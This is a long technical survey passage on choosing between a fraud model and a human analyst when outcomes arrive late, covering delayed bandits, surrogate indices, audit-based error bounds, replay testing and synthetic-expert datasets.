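At the payments desk, the options are the model and the analyst, the signals are "flag" and "no flag", and the reward is a correct decision. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

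1. It counts how often each option led to each signal in the last W rounds and ignores anything older.
2. It averages the rewards that followed each signal, using every outcome that has arrived so far, whichever option produced it.
3. It allows for uncertainty in both estimates and gives each option the highest expected reward that is still plausible.
4. It picks the option with the highest score.

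Signals arrive immediately, so the window can be short. Old outcomes remain useful because the algorithm assumes that the link between signal and outcome never changes.

With S signals, K options, a delay of D rounds and Γ sudden changes, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

ΓW + T√(KS/W) + √(ST) + SD,

if logarithmic factors are ignored. After a change, the signal counts can mislead the algorithm for W rounds, which gives the first term. The delay appears only in the last term, and no longer multiplies the number of changes, as it does for any method that ignores signals. With two signals and five changes in a year, the delay term at the desk is 12,000 instead of 36,000. As with the earlier worst-case bounds, only the change in form is informative.

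In the four-option simulations described earlier, NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant had lower regret than every other method without inside information, even with a delay of 1,000 rounds. Vernade and colleagues had chosen the 800-round window in a trial on the same kind of problem. With a window of 400, the algorithm never settled on the best option, and with 2,000, its results varied much more between runs. The best window length depends on how often changes occur, which a real desk would have to guess.

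### Testing whether the link depends on who decided

NSD-UCRL2 requires that the outcome not depend on the chosen option once the signal is known. For deferral, unflagged decisions must be wrong equally often whether the analyst or the model made them. This condition is doubtful when the person flagging decisions thinks like the analyst.

The second analyst from the previous section, who repeated 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, can serve as a test case. Suppose a decision is flagged when the second analyst disagrees with it, and each decision-maker has handled 1,000 payments since the analyst's decline.

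| | Analyst | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions flagged | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Errors among flagged decisions | 57% | 43% |
| Errors among the rest | 9.3% | 1.6% |
| True error rate | 14% | 10% |
| Estimate from one shared link | 9.8% | 14.2% |

The shared link pools all the outcomes, as NSD-UCRL2 does, and reverses the ranking. A separate link for each decision-maker would give the correct error rates, but each link would have less data, and a new analyst's link would have none.

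The desk can check the condition on old cases by comparing the decision-makers' error rates after the same signal. In this example, the outcomes of 200 unflagged decisions by each would be enough to show the difference. Declined payments never produce an outcome, so the link remains untested for them.

The link can also change when the analyst's accuracy changes, even if the colleague works as before. In the opening example, when the analyst errs on 6 percent of payments, the colleague catches 68 percent of her mistakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of her correct decisions. If both shares stay the same when her error rate reaches 14 percent, the colleague will flag 10.4 percent of her decisions. Applying the old link to that figure gives an estimated error rate of 10.3 percent, which makes her look about as accurate as the model.

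In that case the desk should hold the colleague's detection rates constant instead, and estimate her error rate as

(0.104 − 0.01) / (0.68 − 0.01) = 14 percent.

The better assumption depends on how the signal arises. A download comes before reading and makes it possible, so assuming a fixed chance of reading after a download is reasonable. A flag is a reaction to an existing mistake, so the share of mistakes that are flagged is more likely to stay constant. Old outcomes from a period when an analyst's accuracy changed could show which assumption held.

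Vernade and colleagues also tested what happens when their condition fails. In some rounds, they replaced the signal with a random one and let the reward depend directly on the option. With two options and no delay, NSD-UCRL2 did about as well as the ordinary UCB algorithm when this happened in 10 percent of rounds. At 30 percent, the direct effect was large enough to change which option was best, and NSD-UCRL2 failed to find it, while UCB, which ignores signals, succeeded. With changes and a delay of 500 rounds, NSD-UCRL2 still beat the methods that ignore signals when the condition failed occasionally, but no method solved the problem when it failed in half of rounds.

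### How much a signal can reduce the cost of delay

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) shows when signals help in the worst case. This depends on the link between signal and outcome. It does not depend on how the options produce the signals, even if that process changes arbitrarily.

| Link between signal and outcome | Regret, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Changes arbitrarily | √((K + d)T) |
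| Stable | √((K + min{S, d})T) |

If the link between signals and outcomes is arbitrary, the rate is the same as without signals. The proof uses an example in which one option always produces one signal and all the others produce another. The signal then adds no information beyond the learner's own choice, so the learner still has to wait for the outcome.

With a stable link, the number of signals S replaces the delay d in the formula if S is smaller. For two signals at the desk, the formula's value falls from about 14,800 to 380. This exaggerates the gain in the first year, because the learner must still wait to find out what each signal means. Esposito and colleagues proved that this wait can cause a loss of at least on the order of (d + 1)√S, or about 8,500 at the desk. The loss stops growing once the run is long enough, but at 100 cases a day it would exceed the improved rate for centuries.

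The MetaBIO algorithm works on top of any bandit algorithm that can handle delays. When a signal appears and MetaBIO already has at least d outcomes for it, MetaBIO immediately passes on a slightly optimistic estimate of the signal's average loss, and the underlying algorithm learns from that estimate as if it were the outcome. Otherwise, MetaBIO waits for the outcome. This rule requires far too many outcomes for rare signals. At a desk that flags 5 payments a day, collecting 6,000 outcomes for flagged payments would take more than three years.

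Signals also help little when they have too many possible values. In simulations, the advantage of MetaBIO shrank as the number of possible values grew from 4 to 12. A variant, MetaAdaBIO, therefore ignores signals at first and starts using them only once the accumulated delay is large compared with the number of possible values.

The benchmark in these results is the best single option over the whole period, so they do not guarantee that the system will stop deferring to an analyst when her performance declines and resume when it recovers. Esposito and colleagues left that problem open.

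#### Sharing outcomes between options

Baghi (2026), in *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits*, extended this work by using each late outcome to update every option that could have produced the signal. Suppose the desk sends half its payments to each decision-maker, and the colleague flags 5 percent of the analyst's decisions and 10 percent of the model's. The average flag rate is 7.5 percent. When a flagged decision turns out to be an error, the algorithm adds 0.05/0.075 = 0.67 to the analyst's running loss and 0.10/0.075 = 1.33 to the model's, whoever made the decision. Over many cases, these additions average out to each option's true loss.

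Quick signals help most when there are many similar options. In a simulation with 200 options and six signals, Baghi's algorithm had 68 percent less regret than a well-tuned method without signals when the delay was 10 rounds, and 32 percent less when it was 200 rounds. The algorithm would therefore help a company choosing among 200 analysts more than a desk choosing between two options.

The method requires the same independence condition as NSD-UCRL2. It also assumes that the learner knows how often each option produces each signal and that these rates never change, whereas a deferral system is meant to use changes in the analyst's flag rate to detect her decline. Baghi proved that if the link between signals and outcomes drifts, some of the harm from waiting remains even for a learner that receives the exact losses from d rounds earlier. All the experiments used synthetic data.

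*Impatient Bandits* (2025) compares a useless quick signal, for which the regret bound includes a term for the longest delay, with a perfect one, which makes the problem the same as having no delay.

### Surrogate indices in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they evaluate a programme whose effects take years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early results into one prediction of the final outcome. They fit the prediction on people whose final outcomes are known, apply it to everyone in a newer experiment, and compare the average predictions for participants and non-participants.

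The method needs three assumptions, which have close counterparts at the payments desk:

- Within groups of people with the same recorded characteristics, participation must be as good as random. At the desk, the model and the analyst must receive comparable payments.
- The programme must affect the outcome only through the early results. This is the surrogacy condition, and it corresponds to the requirement that the link not depend on who decided.
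- Early results must predict the outcome equally well in the old and new data. For the desk, a flag must mean the same today as it did two months ago.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-assistance programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it, had found that GAIN raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They tried to estimate this effect from early data without using the trial's long-term result. To learn how early data relate to nine-year employment, they used 13,725 people in three other places. The table gives the results in percentage points.

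| Quarters of early data | Early effect taken at face value | Surrogate index | Effect of the programme not explained by early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the early effect on employment was almost twice that result. The programme helped people find work quickly, but the advantage faded.

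The last column comes from a test by Athey and colleagues. They predicted the final outcome from early results and personal characteristics, then checked whether participation still made a difference. A payments desk could run a similar test by predicting errors from flags and payment features, then checking whether it still matters who decided. Both tests require cases with known outcomes, so neither can confirm that the link holds today.

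The result for six quarters was good even though one assumption failed. Among people with the same early record, the employment rate was about 1 point lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The estimate also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption, without which the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

Even when a programme's whole effect on the late outcome passes through the early results, those results can mislead if something unrecorded influences both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the resulting "surrogate paradox", in which the early effect is positive but the long-term effect is negative. At the desk, a holiday rush might bring more fraud and also leave the colleague less time to notice mistakes, so flags would fall as errors rose.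 *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for such cases.

#### Results from online platforms

Online companies have tested surrogates on a much larger scale. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 test groups. They predicted the effect on day 63 from the first 14 days of the same measure. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time, but the predictions identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that the 63-day results would have led Netflix to launch.

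*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue. A policy aimed at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. These results support predicting the late outcome rather than pursuing the early signal.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought an early effect rarely has the opposite sign from the late one. They also found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself. For a fraud desk, that measurement would be chargebacks from the first few weeks, which take longer to arrive than a colleague's flags.

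Reversals do happen when a change affects quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The participants preferred to learn the links between quick signals and late outcomes from experiments rather than ordinary records, and Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. A deferral system that learns the link from past assignments relies on ordinary records, the weaker kind of evidence, unless it assigned some of those payments at random.

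### Pairing investigators' answers with old labels

Fraud researchers also combine quick and late information by averaging two classifiers. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system that raises 100 alerts a day. Investigators contact the cardholders and report whether each payment was fraudulent. A feedback classifier learns from these recent answers, and a delayed classifier learns from payments old enough for their labels to be reliable. The system's estimate for a payment x is

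P(fraud | x) = w × P_delayed(fraud | x) + (1 − w) × P_feedback(fraud | x),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If a new scam gets 4 percent from the delayed classifier and 60 percent from the feedback classifier, equal weights give 32 percent. That could be enough to raise an alert, since only about 0.2 percent of all the payments in their data were fraudulent.

The delayed classifier has not been trained on the new scam, and the feedback classifier has been trained only on payments risky enough to raise an alert. Carcillo and colleagues call the feedback component very important for following change. Their experiments on 12 million payments from the payments company Worldline compared ways of choosing which payments to investigate, so they do not measure how much combining the two classifiers helps. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) criticises the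 assumption that investigators always label payments correctly, and suggests windows that adapt to the speed of change.

The pairing predicts fraud, but a deferral system could average two estimates of the analyst's error rate in the same way. Two weeks after her error rate jumps to 14 percent, late outcomes still put it at 6 percent, while accurate quick reviews would put it at 14. Weighting them equally gives 10 percent, which is the model's error rate, so the desk would have no reason to prefer the analyst or the model. The average would also be 10 percent if she had not changed and the reviews were too harsh. With a fixed weight, the system cannot distinguish these cases and treats the reviewer's verdict as the truth, whereas a learned link corrects for the reviewer's past mistakes.

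### Using signals to choose which outcomes to check

Sometimes a desk can pay to learn an outcome early, for instance by having an investigator call the cardholder. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the signal to decide which cases deserve this expense. Their algorithm learns from

h + (Q/ρ) × (Y − h),

where h is the error rate the signal predicts, Y is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, ρ is the chance of a check, and Q is 1 if the check took place and 0 if it did not. Without a check, the formula uses the prediction. With a check, it adds the difference between truth and prediction, and dividing by ρ makes up for the cases nobody checked. The average is correct even if the prediction is wrong.

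Checks should be more frequent where the signal leaves more doubt. If 82 percent of flagged decisions and 2 percent of the rest are wrong, the formula that Lee and Kosorok derive implies checking flagged decisions about 2.7 times as often as the others. With ten checks a day, the desk could check one in four flagged decisions and one in eleven unflagged ones. If the analyst then started making mistakes that raised no flags, the checks on unflagged decisions would reveal the change in about nine days, instead of after 60 days. This calculation assumes that a check settles the case correctly and on the same day.

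A check is also more valuable when it could change the deferral rule. If every rule under consideration would send a payment to the analyst, checking its outcome does not help to choose between them. In simulations, the algorithm had lower regret when it used both considerations than when it used either alone. Lee and Kosorok also constructed a problem in which the signal never reveals which option is better, but choosing checks after seeing it still keeps regret below a fixed limit. A learner that has to choose checks beforehand can face regret that grows in proportion to T/B, where B is the number of checks it is allowed.

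### Learning from new cases without labels

If nobody reviews the decisions, the new payments still contain some information. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues tested ways of using such unlabelled cases to keep an image classifier up to date in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2024). Their own method, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, predicts a label for each new image and finds stored images whose true label matches the prediction. It then trains the classifier on a sample of these, favouring the ones that most resemble the new image.

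The table shows accuracy with labels delayed by 100 steps, or 6,400 to 12,800 images. The ordinary method trains on images as their labels arrive.

| Dataset | No delay | Ordinary method | Memory sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo locations (CLOC) | 20.3% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| Landmarks (CGLM) | 24.1% | 14.8% | 22.9% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 63.0% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| School portraits (Yearbook) | 97.0% | 63.0% | 64.6% |

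The method recovered most of the loss on landmarks but little on photo locations and school portraits. Csaba and colleagues attribute the portrait result to the small dataset and to unpredictable changes in fashion. They also tried 12 existing methods that use unlabelled images. With the same amount of computing, these generally did no better than the ordinary method, although one type gained a few points on the portraits.

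A deferral system could weight old outcomes in a similar way when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the analyst errs on 3 percent of payments from regular customers and 18 percent of those from new customers. Her overall error rate is 6 percent when new customers make up a fifth of the payments, and 10.5 percent when they make up half. The desk can calculate the new rate from old outcomes on the same day the mix changes. But like any monitoring of the payments alone, this calculation can't detect expert drift.

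## Choosing and testing a deferral rule on old evidence

Before a payments desk lets its model decide a group of payments without an analyst, it may want a guarantee that the model's current error rate is below some limit, such as 1 percent. Deng proved that old outcomes, however many the desk has, cannot provide this guarantee unless the desk also assumes something about how fast the error rate can rise.

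The proof compares two worlds in which the desk has the same record of payments, model scores, audits and settled outcomes. The model's pending decisions are all correct in the first world and all wrong in the second, so its current error rate is zero in the first and 100 percent in the second. The desk's rule can depend only on the record, so it lets the model decide the same payments in both worlds. Any promise of an error rate below 100 percent is therefore false in the second world.

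Changes more realistic than a jump from no errors to nothing but errors cause the same difficulty. For 60 days after her error rate jumped, the analyst had the same settled record as one who had not changed. A guarantee is possible if the desk knows how its data are changing. Otherwise, it has to assume a maximum speed of change, which its settled outcomes cannot confirm.

### A test for letting the model decide alone

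Deng turned this into a procedure for deciding which payments the model may approve or block by itself. For each candidate group, such as all payments with a fraud score below some cut-off, the desk does the following:

1. It audits a random sample of payments, each with the same known chance of selection, and includes payments that the model decides alone.
2. It uses only the audits whose labels have arrived.
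3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the group.
4. It adds an allowance for change, which is the assumed maximum rise per day multiplied by the average age of the audited payments.
5. If the sum is within the limit, the model may decide the group alone. Otherwise, analysts decide it.

The desk must set the allowance and the period of evidence before it looks at the audit errors. If it tried several periods and kept the most favourable one, the confidence bound would no longer hold.

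With k errors in n audits, the bound is the highest error rate p that satisfies

n × kl(k/n, p) ≤ ln(1/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee and kl is the same measure of fit that KL-PBD uses. If the audits contain no errors, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n).

The desk's ambiguous payments could not meet a 1 percent limit, because the model errs on 10 percent of them. Suppose the desk also receives 100 low-risk payments a day and wants the model to approve these on its own. A thousand audits of such payments have found no fraud. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on their fraud rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.30 percent. The desk assumes that this rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day.

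| Average age of the audited payments | Bound from the audits | Allowance for change | Sum | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.90% | Model |
| 90 days | 0.30% | 0.90% | 1.20% | Analyst |

More audits can compensate for older evidence only up to a certain age. At 60 days, 748 audits without an error would be enough, and at 90 days, 2,995 would be enough. At 100 days, the allowance uses up the whole limit, so no number of audits is enough.

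The desk can also calculate how fast the fraud rate could rise before the group fails. With evidence 60 days old, the group passes if the rate rises by no more than 0.70/60, or about 0.012 points a day. The managers can then discuss whether a rise of 0.7 points in two months is plausible, which is easier than judging an abstract allowance.

Label delay greatly increases the number of audits required. If labels take 60 days and the desk pools W days of audits, the audits are 60 + (W − 1)/2 days old on average. Pooling more days gives the desk more audits but makes them older. For these payments, the best compromise is to pool about 40 days of audits, which requires 37 audits a day, more than a third of the group. If labels arrived at once, 6 a day would be enough.

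These figures are for one group and one test. A desk that tests many cut-offs every day has more chances to approve a bad one by luck, so Deng divides δ among all the tests. With 40 candidate cut-offs for approval and 40 for blocking, the bound from the same thousand audits rises to 0.78 percent in the first period and 1.6 percent in the sixtieth. The group would then fail the test even with no allowance, and the desk would need several times as many audits.

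### Results on transaction data

Deng applied the procedure to three public datasets: IEEE-CIS (online payments), ULB-Worldline (two days of European card payments) and Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions). The table shows the results with no allowance for change.

| Dataset | Limit on fraud among approved cases | Fraud found among them | Cases decided by the model | Cases reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
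| IEEE-CIS | 2% | 1.38% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 0.1% | 0.013% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 2% | 1.93% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100 percent because people also audit some of the cases that the model decides. On the first test day of IEEE-CIS, the procedure had 6,643 settled audits, on average 15 days old, with 85 errors. The bound was 1.906 percent, just within the limit. People decided 490 payments and audited another 308. The model approved 2,777, of which 41, or 1.48 percent, were fraudulent. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would have added 0.15 points to the bound, so this group would have failed, although a smaller one might have passed.

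Automation fell quickly once the procedure allowed for change. On IEEE-CIS, the model decided 71 percent of payments with an allowance of 0.01 points a day, 53 percent with 0.02, 5 percent with 0.05 and none with 0.1.

The datasets contain no real audits and do not record when labels arrived. Deng simulated both, with a delay of three periods, or three days for IEEE-CIS and three hours for ULB-Worldline. The figures are therefore much more favourable than a desk could expect if its labels take 60 days to arrive. In a separate experiment on Elliptic++, where people audited a fifth of the cases, the share of cases the model decided fell from 75 percent without delay to 42 percent with a delay of seven periods.

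On IEEE-CIS, raising the audit rate from 5 to 10 percent reduced the share of payments that people reviewed from 27 to 23 percent, but raising it to 30 percent increased that share to 38 percent. The 5 percent rate gave too little evidence to let the model decide more payments, and at 30 percent the audits themselves took up most of the reviewers' time.

Only Elliptic++ had enough evidence for the model to block cases by itself. In practice, enough evidence would be even harder to get, because blocked payments never produce a chargeback, so the audits would have to rely on an investigator's verdict.

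#### Setting the allowance

The guarantee depends heavily on the allowance. In simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, Deng varied the allowance from zero to one and a half times the correct value. The test wrongly passed a group in up to 99.96 percent of runs with no allowance and in up to 61 percent with half the correct value. The correct value reduced this to 4 percent. One and a half times the correct value almost eliminated the mistake but cut the chance of passing a safe group from 29.5 to 1.2 percent.

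Deng also tried to estimate the allowance from the earlier part of each dataset. The audits were so few that the estimated ceilings on change were typically 8 to 16 times the entire risk limit. The allowance is therefore a management decision, informed by records of past changes where they exist.

### When human review is the fallback

A group that fails the test goes to the analysts. This protects the desk from a model whose evidence is out of date, but it assumes the analysts are accurate. Deng does not bound their error rate, and the datasets contain no analyst decisions that could be used to do so. The two-worlds argument applies to analysts too, because their outcomes from two months ago are compatible with any error rate today.

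Suppose the desk tests the analyst on day 259, when her error rate has been 14 percent for almost 60 days. Her latest 1,000 outcomes contain about 60 errors, which gives an upper bound of 8.0 percent. Adding an allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day raises the bound to 8.6 percent, still far below her true rate. Covering the jump would take an allowance of about 0.12 points a day, which would raise her bound to 16 percent. With the same allowance, the model's 100 errors in 1,000 outcomes would give a bound of more than 20 percent. The comparison would still favour the analyst, although she is now the worse of the two.

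Sending a payment to her is therefore safe only if the desk has current evidence about her as well. Random audits of her decisions would help if auditors could settle cases quickly, for instance by calling the cardholder. Audits that wait for chargebacks would produce evidence as old as the rest of her record.

Human review also has to happen in time. In at least 5 percent of the simulated periods on ULB-Worldline, the evidence was so thin that every case went to analysts. Deng counts such reviews but does not model how long they take. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator of Pix transfers, a held transfer goes through if nobody reviews it before the deadline. Cutting the team from six analysts to three left 77 percent of one rule's alerts unreviewed. With six analysts, 52 percent went unreviewed when their hours were spread evenly, compared with 2 percent when their hours followed the daily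 pattern of transfers. Falling back on a team that is too small or poorly scheduled would therefore often mean approving the payment without review.

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues) argues that a system in a changing environment should switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty instead of relying on one. At the desk, that would have to include uncertainty about the analyst. A policy that always sends more cases to the analyst when the model's evidence gets old would repeat the mistake of day 259.

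### Replaying old cases

A desk can compare rules by replaying its past cases in order, but the replay must withhold each label until the date it actually arrived. Awad and Sengar do this with a queue. When a case arrives, the model makes a prediction, and the replay stores that prediction with the date the label is due. At each step, the replay releases the labels that are due, and the model learns from them. The replay scores the original prediction, even if the updated model would answer differently. A replay of a deferral rule must also store who decided each case and what the expert answered.

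A replay that releases labels too early can favor the worse rule. In the earlier example of a 60-day bad spell, following the late outcomes led to about 480 extra errors, while always using the analyst led to 240. With immediate labels, the rule that follows outcomes would react within two days and avoid most of the 240 errors made by always using the analyst, so it would look better.

Final labels can also leak future information into the replay. If the customer disputed a payment on day 100, the replay has to treat it as undisputed on day 99. Using the final label throughout would hide the bias that maturity correction is meant to remove, so a rule without the correction would look as good as one with it.

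Labels that the system requests also take time to arrive. Gomes and colleagues say that methods that request extra labels can look unrealistically good if the test provides them immediately, especially when a human has to supply them. They recommend reporting the cost and delay of these labels. A new rule may also need approval before it is used. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, a study of real financial systems, reports that delays in both labelling and deployment affect how well remedies for drift work. If the desk needs two weeks to approve a rule, the replay should start using it two weeks after training.

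#### Longer delays and measured performance

Parreira and Prati (2026) tested seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets in *Feature-based reservoir of dynamic subspaces for data streams under intermediate latency*. Prati and de Faria report that measured performance fell as the delay grew. Csaba and colleagues saw such a decline in image-classification tests, and more computing power was not enough to prevent it. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues, 2026) examines how drift detectors perform with late and missing labels.

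Part of a measured change in performance may come from how it was measured. Prati and de Faria point out that if the delay is unrelated to the model or the true answer, performance on the labelled cases is out of date but otherwise unbiased. But fraudulent and legitimate payments usually take different amounts of time to confirm. In one simulated stream, positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative cases took 5. Recall, the share of positive cases that the model caught, appeared to be 86 percent when it was really 71 percent. However, in 200 runs on another simulated stream with unequal delays, the average error in recall was close to zero, so late confirmation does not always inflate measured recall.

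#### Labels that depend on the decision

Missing labels caused much larger errors. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 frauds. The desk eventually learns about the 20 frauds it approved, but it audits only a random tenth of the flagged payments. It therefore knows of 28 frauds, 8 of which the model flagged, and calculates a recall of 29 percent instead of 80 percent. Counting each audited payment as ten turns the 8 into 80 and gives the correct recall.

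Prati and de Faria simulated this arrangement on 284,807 real card payments. The uncorrected recall was 43 percentage points too low on average, and counting each audited payment as ten reduced the error to half a point. They also tried filling in missing labels with the model's estimated probabilities, after correcting those probabilities using the labels that had arrived. This left an error of 1 point when labels arrived immediately and 14 points when they were delayed. The weighting works only if the desk knows each payment's chance of being audited, which requires careful records outside a simulation.

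### Test data with synthetic experts

Even a carefully dated replay of old cases lacks the analyst's answers on payments she never saw, so researchers often test deferral on data with simulated experts, which can supply an answer for every case.

In FiFAR, the bank-account dataset that Alves released, the applications are synthetic as well as the analysts. Each analyst starts from the true label and sometimes gets it wrong, with probabilities

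P(reject | legitimate) = σ(β₀ − αs) and P(accept | fraud) = σ(β₁ + αs).

Here s is a weighted sum of the application's features and the model's score, and σ converts any number into a probability. A high s makes an analyst more likely to accept the application. The constants β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α determines how much the errors depend on the case. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, some use only a few features, and some reject too many older applicants.

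The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take, and its 300 test scenarios vary the team, its capacity and absences. One training version has only one analyst's answer per case, as a real record would. But the formulas contain no term for time, so an analyst's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes. The underlying applications also don't record when labels arrived, so anyone studying delay has to invent those dates.

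*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* presents DeCCaF, a method that trains one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate whether a particular analyst will be right. The second model learns from the whole team's answers, so it can work with one answer per case. An optimiser then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost without exceeding any analyst's capacity. In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. It learns from cases with known true answers, so these tests did not measure how well it would perform while recent outcomes were pending.

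PixSim, the simulator from Zeimarani and colleagues, adds the reporting delays and the review queue that FiFAR lacks. Its simulated payments are based on published statistics. With settings based on 2025 data, the simulated system recovered 9.6 percent of the money in dispute, compared with an actual 9.0 percent. Under the rules of February to April 2026, it recovered 11.4 percent, compared with an actual 14.2 percent.

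The simulator shows that the ranking of rules can depend on staffing. With six analysts, a rule with fixed cut-offs lost 12 percent of the victims' money, while a rule that raised fewer alerts when the queue was long lost 22 percent. With three analysts, both rules lost between 31 and 32 percent.

The analysts are the weak point of PixSim. They refuse 85 percent of fraudulent transfers from stolen accounts, 55 percent of scams in which the victim authorised the payment, and 3 percent of legitimate transfers they review. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed these figures because they had no public source for them, and they never change for a given type of fraud. The rules in their benchmark were also fixed before the test began, so the results do not yet show how a rule would learn from late reports.

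| Test data | Experts | Outcomes | Changes in expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiFAR | 50 synthetic analysts who answer every case | True answers without arrival dates | None on the same kind of case |
| PixSim | Simulated analysts with assumed accuracy | True outcomes and simulated report times | None within a type of fraud |

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* provides simulated experts whose accuracy changes as they work, ranging from almost constant performance to rapid fatigue. Combining these experts with realistic reporting delays would be a useful next step, though the results would still depend on the assumed fatigue curves.

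#### Missing real data

Real expert answers are scarce. In 2023, Alves knew of only two suitable public datasets with several real experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays and answers from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets rated by 170 crowd workers, who each rated about 87. Researchers can learn little from such small samples about how one person's accuracy varies with the type of case, and even less about how it changes over time.

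*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tests deferral on Collab-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays with expert annotations. It describes itself as the first such evaluation on real medical images, although Hemmer and colleagues had already used the older X-ray set. The paper's new method, which can show the expert the AI's advice when it hands over a case, did better than a standard deferral method. According to the paper, the dataset is only moderate in size.

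To test a deferral rule under late outcomes, researchers would need the answers of named experts over several years, the model's answer to each case, and the date of every report and reversal. They would also need some randomly assigned cases and some random audits of declined payments. A desk that normally sends all 100 ambiguous payments a day to the analyst could start collecting the random assignments by giving the model a random 5 of them, which would cause only 0.2 extra errors a day, or 73 a year.
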